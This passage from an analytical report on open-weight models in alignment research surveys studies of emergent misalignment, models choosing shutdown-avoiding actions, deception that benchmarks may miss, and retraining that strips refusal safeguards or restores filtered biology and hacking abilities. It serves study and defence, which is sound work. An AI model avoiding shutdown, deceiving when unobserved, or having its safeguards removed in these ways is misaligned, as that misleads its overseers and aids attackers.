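Researchers working with open-weight models took much of their method from OpenAI's paper, and their results largely agree with it. The main benefit of open weights here was that many independent groups could check and challenge the findings. In OpenAI's experiments, fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples was enough to undo the misalignment that insecure code had caused. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery at first, but traces most of it to a difference in the length of the training answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly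 make models misaligned and then aligned again. This doesn't refute OpenAI's result for GPT-4o, but it is a good reason to check it for the same flaw.

Even the percentages are uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) gives evidence that scores change substantially when a different judge grades the same answers, and that the usual test doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The large difference between good and harmful advice in the Vetter experiments is more reliable than the exact percentages.

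### What weights leave out

Vetter and colleagues also wanted to know where the harmful features came from. Nobody outside the companies knows what data the four models were trained on, so the researchers searched a million web documents from the open training data of Ai2's Olmo 3. The documents that activated the features most strongly often concerned villains, manipulation or domination.

Fine-tuning models on those documents didn't reliably make them misaligned, even after the researchers had turned the documents into answers to questions. Question-and-answer pairs that an AI had written on the same themes had a stronger effect, with up to 10% of the models' answers misaligned. The researchers couldn't tell whether the format or the AI's phrasing made the difference. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) produced broad misalignment with human-written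 answers from a chemistry forum, and the lowest-rated answers produced more of it than the highest-rated ones. The forum text was originally written as questions and answers, so the format may matter more than who wrote the text.

Neither study could show how the features formed during pretraining. Vetter and colleagues didn't know whether the documents they found were in the four models' training data. The direct test would have required training models with and without such documents, and they couldn't afford the computing.

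### Pythia

EleutherAI built Pythia in 2023 to make this kind of question easier to study. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. The team trained one model of each size on the Pile and another on a copy without near-duplicates. Each model processed about 300 billion tokens, and the models received their data in the same order. The team published 154 checkpoints for each model and a tool that recovers the exact text used at each training step.

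Pythia let researchers compare models of different sizes at the same point in training, knowing what data each had been trained on. Earlier families of models didn't allow all of this. OpenAI had published GPT-2 but not its training data. Meta's OPT models went up to 175 billion weights, but researchers had as few as two checkpoints for some of them.

Biderman and colleagues tried this out in three experiments:

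- **Gender bias.** They went back to earlier checkpoints and repeated the last 7% or 21% of training with most pronouns changed to feminine ones. This reduced bias on a test designed to measure it.
- **Memorisation.** They asked whether models were more likely to memorise passages from a particular part of training, and found that a passage's position made no difference.
- **Frequency of facts.** About 45% of the way through training, models with at least 2.8 billion weights began to do better on questions whose terms appeared more often in the data. Smaller models mostly did not.

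None of these is about controlling very capable AI, so Pythia's value to alignment depends mainly on what other people did with it. They have used it for quite different purposes. *Hidden Holes* (2024), for example, applies topology to language models and gives the checkpoints as its main reason for using Pythia.

Pythia also advanced capabilities slightly as a side effect. The team found that it could train models with fewer than a billion weights on batches four to eight times as large as usual, which made some training runs up to ten times faster. But the team had put consistency between models ahead of the best performance from each one, which a group mainly interested in capabilities would have had little reason to do.

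### Alignment Pretraining

Geodesic Research used the same approach to study an alignment question. Training data contains a lot of text about AI, including science fiction and safety researchers' descriptions of how AI might deceive people. A model that learns from this text to predict bad behavior from AI might behave badly itself when acting as an AI assistant.

To test this, *Alignment Pretraining* compares four models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary data, and the second on the same data with most text about AI removed. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary data plus AI-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems chose badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's. Each model then answered 4,174 questions by choosing between an aligned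 action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. The added documents covered the situations in only some of the questions.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, situations the documents covered | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

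The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones. Their effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover and lasted through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When the team then told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. Training on the good examples also lowered average scores on ordinary tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

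This is good evidence that pretraining data can affect how a model answers such questions, but weaker evidence about what it would do on real tasks. The models were too limited for realistic tests with tools or long conversations, and the team had the resources to train each version only once. Some results are also hard to explain. After the later training, the model trained on text about AI behaving badly made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. The good examples also failed to protect models from emergent misalignment.

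Another result weakens the case for training from scratch. The team added the good examples only in a final billion tokens of training. After the later stages, that model chose misaligned actions 15% of the time, compared with 13% for a model given good examples throughout. Researchers can therefore apply the technique to an existing model, including one from a company, though testing a filter, as EleutherAI did, still requires pretraining.

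Each full run took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. For the ordinary model, the team saved most of one run by reusing a checkpoint from EleutherAI's filtering study. The team took its data for the later stages from Ai2. The paper says the work would not have happened without open contributions from EleutherAI, Ai2, Hugging Face and the company Zyphra. Acknowledgements tend to be generous, but the reused checkpoint and data show how one group's releases can make another's alignment research cheaper.

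### What non-profits add now

In 2026, Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 62% of the papers that Dunivin counted as using several model families, Meta's Llama in 41% and DeepSeek in 26%. Dunivin has no separate category for models from EleutherAI and Ai2. The less common open-weight families, including some from companies, together appeared in 31% of those papers and in 7% of the papers that used a single family. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* also finds that Qwen dominates adoption. If a non-profit now released only the weights of another general-purpose model, most researchers would already have an alternative.

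Researchers may choose these models for reasons other than openness. Dunivin found that researchers at Chinese institutions used Chinese open-weight models much more often than other researchers, but were no more likely to use open-weight models from elsewhere. Price, performance and familiarity probably matter more than openness, and a small non-profit can rarely compete with Alibaba on those.

Ai2's data is harder to replace. Vetter and colleagues studied only models from companies, but they needed Ai2's data because none of those companies had published their own. A corpus can be useful without a model trained on it, so a funder could support open data without paying for a large training run. Researchers need both the corpus and the model when they want to know what a particular model learned from particular text.

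Even then, openness may not be enough to attract researchers. Vetter and colleagues worked only with models that already had published sparse autoencoders. A fully open model without such tools would have been little use to them, however good its documentation. For some alignment research, funding tools for an existing open model may do more good than funding the training of another.

The remaining arguments for non-profits to train their own models are therefore mostly about full openness and experiments with the training itself. These arguments favour small and medium-sized models, since few non-profits could afford to repeat a frontier developer's pretraining several times with different data.

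### Whether small-model results carry over

Some results hold across a wide range of model sizes. Researchers have produced emergent misalignment in models with fewer than a billion weights as well as in GPT-4o, so a small model is a reasonable place to start studying it. Other results appear only above a certain size. One example is the link in Pythia between accuracy and how often facts appear in the training data, which a study of only the smaller models would have missed.

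The best test of work like Geodesic's used larger models from companies. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) continued the training of Google's Gemma 3 models and of GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model with about 110 billion weights. In their main experiment, the model assigned ships to trade routes. The team first trained it on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who followed an ethical charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the choice that followed the charter also maximised profit.

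When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the team replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, both versions knew the charter about equally well and endorsed it about as often, so asking the model about its values would not have revealed the difference.

This limits what anyone can conclude from the Geodesic result. Good dispositions from early training may survive later training that is compatible with them, but disappear after a few examples that reward something else. A frontier developer that trains a model on a huge number of tasks will probably include some such examples by accident. In a separate experiment with a newer Gemma model, the charter documents also had much less effect when the team used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful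 answers, than when it trained the model on examples.

Model size also mattered. A Gemma model with 4 billion weights showed no effect from the documents at any amount the team tried, so a group that could afford only that model might have abandoned the method. The effect also varied between the larger models. The team left two of the charter's seven rules out of the fine-tuning examples, and the documents raised compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air but only from 26% to 37% in the 27-billion-weight Gemma.

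Baines and colleagues warn that their methods may not match what frontier companies do, because the companies publish so little about this stage of training. Researchers can therefore reach the wrong answer even with a model of the right size if its training differs too much. Still, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that closed developers frequently adopt techniques and safeguards first developed on open-weight models.

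A result from small models is most convincing when it holds across several sizes and someone has repeated it on a much larger model. Non-profits can test several sizes with model families like Pythia, but to repeat the result on a much larger model they need either a company's open weights or help from a frontier developer.

### Access without publication

Developers could let outside researchers study closed models without publishing them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, a researcher can only query the model and read what it writes. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. White-box access covers all of the model's internal activity and allows fine-tuning.

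A company could provide even white-box access through an interface on its own computers, without handing over the weights. This would let outsiders test ideas on frontier models, which no non-profit can train. It would also create risks for the company, because researchers can sometimes work out a model's size and design from its output probabilities, and a dishonest researcher could misuse a version without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with methods that other industries already use for audits.

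So far, developers have offered much less access. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that outside access still depends on each developer's discretion, and access to models' internals and training data is highly limited. It mentions some deeper arrangements with government institutes, Apollo and METR (another testing organisation). These are mainly for checking particular models, and a researcher with an unfashionable idea may have no way to get similar access. Companies also retire old models, which makes it impossible to repeat experiments on them.

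Better access to closed models could eventually replace open weights for much interpretability and fine-tuning research. Experiments like Geodesic's would still need openly trained models unless developers also let outsiders decide what goes into a pretraining run.

A non-profit could instead run such experiments itself and keep the models private. OpenAI learned a lot about emergent misalignment without publishing any weights, and Vetter and colleagues released their code but withheld their misaligned models and the data that produced them. Geodesic's comparison would have had the same result if Geodesic had published only the paper.

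But other researchers would then have had to trust the results or pay to repeat them. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, each of Geodesic's full runs would cost about $40,000, which is little for a company but a lot for a graduate student. A group could share its models privately, but it would have to vet researchers and could turn away its critics. For a model as small as Geodesic's, secrecy would probably hinder alignment research more than it improved safety.

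## Whether the risks of publishing weights can be contained

Geodesic's models are too weak to help anyone do much harm, but a more capable model might help someone break into computer networks or work with a dangerous pathogen. This risk is separate from whether a release speeds up frontier developers. Even if those developers learned nothing from a model, it could still be useful to a criminal they would refuse to serve.

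Publishing a model's weights removes most ways of stopping criminals from using it. The danger depends on how much the model adds to the tools they already have, and on whether developers can build safeguards that still work after release.

### Why publication can't be undone

A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban users, fix safeguards that people have bypassed, and withdraw the model. Once it has published the weights, it can't rely on any of these measures. Hosting sites may agree to take the files down, but people who already have copies can keep and share them. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but a criminal will ignore it. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but copies soon spread beyond them.

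The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses open weights in some of its own research. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) says that releasing a model with dangerous abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Safeguards that developers add after pretraining are also weaker once other people have the weights. A model taught to refuse dangerous requests still keeps most of what it learned in pretraining, and anyone with the weights can retrain it to stop refusing. According to EleutherAI's filtering study, even safeguards designed to resist tampering had consistently failed within a few hundred steps of further training.

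Some developers hardly try to contain the risks. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The model refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, which is how much they increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies already allow. For example, a model that can explain how to do something harmful isn't necessarily a new danger, because a search engine may give the same explanation. The comparison has to be with actual closed models, whose safeguards also fail.

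The paper sets out six steps for estimating marginal risk. One of its examples is the use of AI to find security flaws in software:

1. **Identify the threat.** Individual hackers, small groups or states could automate the search for flaws.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** Attackers already have automated tools for this, and they need only one flaw, whereas defenders have to protect against all of them.
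3. **Describe the existing defences.** Defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and build systems in layers so that one flaw isn't enough.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model this way. Closed models are easier to monitor, but their developers may struggle to tell an attacker from a security professional.
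5. **Ask how easily defences could adapt.** Language models can also help defenders test software and analyse malicious programs.
6. **State the assumptions.** Defenders have to keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and better models must not tip the balance sharply towards attackers.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" concluded that, as of early 2024, open weights added little risk that attackers would use AI to find software vulnerabilities, but a lot of risk from fake sexual images of real people. Open image models had made these images much easier to produce, could run on a phone, and had already done documented harm.

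The paper also found that six of the seven earlier misuse studies it checked had not completed all the steps. That is a fair criticism of confident claims about danger, but incomplete studies don't show that the risk is low. Two of the paper's 25 authors worked at EleutherAI, and others worked at Meta and Hugging Face, which also publish models.

For a safety funder, the framework's biggest gap is that it leaves out scenarios in which AI takes control from people. Kapoor and colleagues also say that it offers no way to detect kinds of harm nobody has thought of, or to weigh a release's risks against its benefits.

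### What governments have decided

In 2023 President Biden asked the US Department of Commerce for a report on open models. NTIA, an agency within the department, wrote the report and considered restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the risks, and accepting or promoting openness. In 2024 it recommended monitoring. It advised the government not to restrict the weights of powerful models "at this time", but to collect evidence and be ready to act on it, possibly by restricting access to models. Like EleutherAI's argument in 2021, this was a judgement about the models of its time.

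The US government has not adopted a general restriction since then. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary government testing of the most advanced models. In August, officials told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would be exempt from the testing, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* describes reports that the White House was also considering bans on particular Chinese models and preferred these to a blanket ban. Such a ban could stop American businesses from using a model, but it would not remove the copies that criminals already had.

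The monitoring that NTIA recommended continues in some form. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated GLM-5.2 and judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released, though well behind the strongest closed American models.

China may go further. In October 2026 its government proposed export controls on advanced AI, including the weights of some very large or highly ranked models. One threshold is 2 trillion weights, which Kimi K3 exceeds. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the commerce ministry cited the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure, but also promised simpler procedures for open-source AI, such as automatic licences. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies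 since 16 October, while officials consider the draft. If licences are automatic, Chinese companies may publish almost as many models as before.

### Filtering the pretraining data

If refusal training fails because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model, a developer could try to keep the model from learning it. EleutherAI and AISI tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtering training data. They used a public test of "proxy" knowledge, meaning biology that is related to dangerous work but fairly harmless in itself, rather than real instructions for making weapons. Some of the test's questions were too easy to guess (always choosing the longest answer scored 46%), so the team dropped those that other models could answer from the options alone.

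The team filtered the data in up to two stages. The first stage flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. In a test on labelled documents, it caught about 98% of those it was meant to catch, but more than half of what it flagged was irrelevant. In the second stage, a small AI model read the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back.

The team tried a strong filter and a weak one. The strong filter discarded everything the list flagged, about 8% of documents in the main part of training and 9% in a shorter final part. The weak filter did the same in the main part but used both filtering stages in the final part, where it removed about 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The table gives the models' scores before any tampering. Guessing would score about 25% on both versions of the biology test.

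| Training data | Biology test, options shown | Biology test, options hidden | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43% | 36% | 56% |
| Strong filter | 35% | 24% | 56% |
| Weak filter | 34% | 27% | 58% |

The filtered models did little better than chance when they couldn't compare the options, and their general ability hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it is poor evidence that filtering improves a model.

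The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology papers. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid those other safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. Many people retrain open models for ordinary purposes and could weaken a safeguard without meaning to.

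The resistance that filtering provides is modest in absolute terms. The longest attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, and the researchers accept that anyone who could start such an attack could probably afford to continue it. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good data, because the dataset used in the study, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. If so, filtering makes an attack more expensive but doesn't rule it out.

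The study reports several other limits:

- **Information in the prompt.** Another kind of safeguard helped when the prompt supplied the missing knowledge, but no combination withstood every attack the team tried.
- **False information.** The team also trained filtered models on deliberately incorrect biology. This did no better than filtering alone and often raised their scores on the test.
- **Realism.** The models could handle only text, had no training as assistants and were weaker than other open models of their size. A multiple-choice test also can't measure whether someone could carry out an attack.
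- **Behaviour.** Filtering out toxic text has not reliably made models safer in other studies. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for general tendencies, which a model can pick up from many kinds of text.

The last point limits how much the method can help with alignment. A model that lacks certain facts may still have bad dispositions, although Geodesic had some success removing text about AI.

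### Safety research that looks like capabilities work

*Deep Ignorance* makes it difficult to separate safety research from open model training. The team spent its share of a $476,000 computing contract on the same kind of pretraining that companies do. It chose the data for the final part of training to raise the unfiltered model's biology score, because a low score would have meant there was little biology knowledge for filtering to remove. It then published 18 models, along with code and most of the training data.

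The team aimed to produce models that knew less, and other researchers can use these models to study how ignorance works inside a model, though a critic who classifies work by what it produces would call this capabilities research. The marginal risk was very small because better open models already existed. The team withheld the documents it had filtered out, which would have given an attacker a ready-made collection of the missing material.

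The study could still affect misuse indirectly. If filtering works, that strengthens the case for publishing more capable models, and O'Brien worries that developers already trust filtering too much.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before publishing a model, developers often test how well it refuses harmful requests, but these tests reveal little about what an attacker could turn it into afterwards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to measure this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI trained private versions of the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and at hacking. It assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

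In biology, the extra training raised scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. It still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology applies to models that could give novices significant help in creating a known threat. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web access.

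The hacking version improved very little. It scored below o3 and couldn't complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches, and had little to do with security.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss would increase the biological abilities of open models at most slightly, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They tested retrained versions of gpt-oss, which is much more demanding than counting refusals. They didn't retrain the rival open models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But they had little training data of the most relevant kinds, so a determined attacker might make the model more capable than they did. OpenAI was also evaluating its own product, and it didn't test whether further training could make the model better at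 improving AI systems, because it considered the model far from dangerous in that respect.

The study also gives a reason to be cautious about filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biological data in gpt-oss's pretraining, yet the model did about as well on biology as a comparable OpenAI model trained without that reduction. EleutherAI's filter went much further and tried to remove nearly all of it, but a large model may still learn a subject from whatever is left.

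Wallace and colleagues also identified a weakness in relying on marginal risk. Each developer can truthfully say that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the one before it, while the total danger keeps growing. For instance, if ten successive releases each raised some dangerous ability by 5%, that ability would end up 63% above its starting point. Developers therefore need an absolute limit as well as a comparison with existing models.

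### The gap in hacking ability

Open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models on Epoch's index of cyber capabilities. In July, AISI put the gap at 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap widened again between July and October.

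AISI's longer figure came from simulated attacks on company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which came out less than seven months earlier. The simulated networks have no defenders watching for intruders, so they are easier to attack than well-protected real ones. But AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so an attacker might get more out of them.

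AISI treats the gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have comparable tools without safeguards. This works only if the fixes reach people quickly. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Each fix that defenders publish may therefore also help attackers, no matter how far ahead the closed models are.

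The Firefox result casts doubt on Kapoor and colleagues' assumption that better models would not shift the advantage to attackers, although it came from an experiment and is not the evidence of real criminal use that they looked for in 2024. Their estimate of low marginal risk for this threat needs redoing with current models.

### Small research models and near-frontier models

Publishing a small research model is as irreversible as publishing a large one, and the small model's safeguards are as easy to remove, but removing them gains an attacker very little. Someone who wanted help with a crime would have no reason to retrain EleutherAI's models when much better ones are free to download. The risk of misuse is therefore a weak objection to publishing general-purpose models like these.

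An open-weight model near the frontier may give attackers abilities they could otherwise get only from models that a company monitors. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes basing the scrutiny of a release on how the model's abilities compare with those of the best closed models. An open model that surpassed them would need the most thorough testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards. Monitoring can warn people about misuse, but it can't bring the weights back, and no safeguard tested so far would reliably contain a dangerous model once it is released, so most of the protection has to come before release.

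The number of weights is only a rough guide to which kind of model a developer has. A small model trained on dangerous biology could be more harmful than a large general one. Small models also keep getting better. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that run on a home computer's graphics processor matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models could eventually reach OpenAI's High level if progress continues at a similar pace.

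## Whether alignment value can be measured

A funder who wants to pay for alignment but not general capability needs a way to tell them apart from outside the project. Hendrycks and Mazeika advised researchers to measure a project's effect on both, but this works only if the safety test isn't itself a measure of general ability. Researchers have since checked dozens of safety tests for this fault. A published model or dataset is harder to value, because most of its effects come through what other people do with it.

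### How to test a safety benchmark

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that gives each model a score. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined benchmarks that researchers and companies treat as measures of safety. They wanted to know whether a developer could raise the scores simply by making a model more capable. If so, the developer could present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. Their method has four steps:

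1. **Collect scores on tests of ability.** They used 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language, and 26 chat models. They analysed 27 base models, which have had only pretraining, separately.
2. **Put the tests on the same scale.** They adjusted each test's scores so that the average was 0 and the standard deviation was 1.
3. **Combine them into one capability score.** A technique called principal component analysis finds the weighted total that spreads the models out as much as possible. This single number captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' scores.
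4. **Compare it with each safety benchmark.** They ranked the models by capability and by safety, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, 0% means there is no overall tendency either way, and −100% means the order is reversed.

An invented example with five models and two ability tests shows the arithmetic. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals.

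| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | −2.1 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 30 | 58 | −0.7 | 35 | 40 |
| C | 40 | 60 | 0 | 45 | 80 |
| D | 50 | 62 | 0.7 | 42 | 50 |
| E | 60 | 70 | 2.1 | 60 | 60 |

Model A is 1.41 standard deviations below average in maths and 1.55 below in knowledge. Because there are only two tests and their scores rise together, the technique gives them equal weight. A's capability score is therefore the sum of −1.41 and −1.55 divided by the square root of 2, or −2.1.

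The Spearman correlation for five models is 1 − 6S/120, where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. The truthfulness ranking matches the capability ranking except that C and D are swapped, so S is 2 and the correlation is 90%. For jailbreaks, S is 22 and the correlation is −10%. A developer that replaced model C with model E would raise its truthfulness score from 45 to 60 without any safety research, but its resistance to jailbreaks would fall.

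### Which benchmarks track capability

Ren and colleagues counted a correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, their tests of ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. The table gives some of their results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
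|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (a test used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loan approvals | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get around its refusals | −31.4% |
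| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids unethical behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge related to biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks they examined tracked capability closely. Several of these, including MT-Bench, come from work that researchers call alignment.

When a safety measure has a strong negative correlation with general capability, the problem it measures has grown as models have improved, which is a good reason to fund separate work on it. Dangerous knowledge is the clearest case. More capable models usually have more dangerous knowledge of biology, but the models in EleutherAI's study that were trained on strongly filtered data had less of it, with no loss of general ability. An outsider can tell from those two measurements that filtering had an effect that ordinary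 progress would not have had.

The way researchers calculate a score can matter as much as the property they want to measure. For example, the Brier score and RMS calibration error are both common measures of calibration, but across language models the first had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy and the second only 20.1%.

The Brier score behaves this way because it is the sum of two parts. The first is the squared gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The second, for answers given with the same confidence, is the share that are right multiplied by the share that are wrong. A lower score is better. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that is 80% confident but right 90% of the time is less well calibrated, yet its score is 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10. A funder comparing the two models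 by Brier score would reward the second model for its accuracy. RMS calibration error leaves out the second part of the sum.

### What a correlation can't establish

A correlation across models doesn't show what a particular method causes. Suppose a researcher finds a way to raise model C's truthfulness from 45 to 55 without changing its maths or knowledge. That would improve safety without increasing capability. But C's rank would stay the same, so the correlation would still be 90%. Anyone who rejected the project because its benchmark tracks capability would have made a mistake.

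The obvious remedy is to compare the same model with and without the method. Ren and colleagues thought this was too weak as a rule for a whole field and preferred benchmarks that exclude capability by design, because once a benchmark becomes popular, developers face pressure to raise their scores by any means. The rule is more practical for a funder, who can ask an applicant for this comparison.

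A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a forum post about the paper, argued that the correlation could come partly from safety work, because more capable models tend to be newer and their developers may have done more of that work on them. If developers began removing weapons knowledge from their best models, the strong negative correlation for WMDP could turn positive. The commenter added that researchers could make a benchmark look independent of capability by choosing suitable models. In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations don't establish causes and depend on the choice of models and capability tests, but saw them as a starting point for funders and researchers who want to know which safety problems will remain as models grow.

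The choice of models makes a large difference. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied a benchmark on which models label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Across the first nine models, the share of harmless records that a model labelled correctly correlated at 85% with its score on a broad test of academic knowledge. Across 20 models, the correlation was 16%. The benchmark's headline score, which gives much more weight to catching unsafe records, correlated at 76% with the knowledge test. The headline score also has a worse flaw, which is that a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models that gave usable answers.

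A property can also matter even if it improves with capability. *Safetywashing* argues that safety researchers should leave such properties to capabilities researchers, who will improve them anyway. This assumes that the benchmark measures what people are worried about. A model that deceived its users only when it expected to get away with it could score very well on TruthfulQA, and the post acknowledges that a high correlation may only mean that a benchmark misses ways the property could fail to improve with capability. The improvement could also come too late, if models become dangerous before they become reliable enough.

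The correlations change over time as well. When TruthfulQA was new, larger models did worse on it because they repeated popular misconceptions more often. The trend later reversed as models grew larger still. An assessor would have concluded from the early results that scaling makes models less truthful, and from the 2024 results that it makes them more truthful.

A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, since a test that assigned scores at random would have a correlation near zero. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks that the designers had specified in advance. In 79%, the main or only result was a pass or fail rate, which treats a trivial failure like a catastrophic one. Most existing benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to whether a project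 would help with the unfamiliar failures of much more capable AI.

### Newer attempts to separate the two

The single capability score has held up reasonably well. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that one factor still accounted for 79.4% of the variation in a recent group of frontier models' scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) objects that principal component analysis lets quirks of individual tests, such as their wording or answer format, affect the capability score. This makes the exact correlations less certain, but it is unlikely to turn a correlation of 80% into a low one.

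Researchers have had some success designing tests that capability alone can't pass. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy. They first gave a model a reason to say something false, such as a request to write a press statement for someone who would benefit from a falsehood. They then asked it about the same fact several times in neutral terms to find out what it believed. They counted a model as lying if its statement contradicted its neutral answer, whether or not that answer was true. Accuracy depended only on whether the neutral answer matched the facts.

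On a test that scores accuracy and honesty separately, training compute across 27 models had an 87.3% correlation with accuracy and a −59.9% correlation with honesty. A funder could use this test to distinguish a project that made models more honest from one that only made them better informed. But the test doesn't count evasive answers as lies, so a model could score well by avoiding the question. Its automated grading also disagreed with human graders in about one case in seven.

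Another approach is to compare equally capable models. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) describes 14 models that could do a shopping task almost equally well once they knew what the user wanted, but whose scores for working that out varied almost threefold. The audit by Wang and colleagues similarly found that models from different developers differed in safety even when their scores on knowledge tests were similar.

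The broadest recent study, *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), found more overlap between alignment and capability. It tested 24 models in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as resisting manipulation and accepting correction. Models that behaved well in one respect usually behaved well in others, and one general factor explained 60.2% of the variation. Among the 19 models with a published capability rating, this factor correlated with capability at 0.72, so capability could account for about half of the differences in general alignment (0.72² ≈ 0.52).

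Some of the other half may be measurement error rather than alignment. The half that correlates with capability may include real safety work, since the companies with the best models can also afford the most safety training. Petrova and Burden warn that the general factor may exist only because developers train for many kinds of good behaviour at once.

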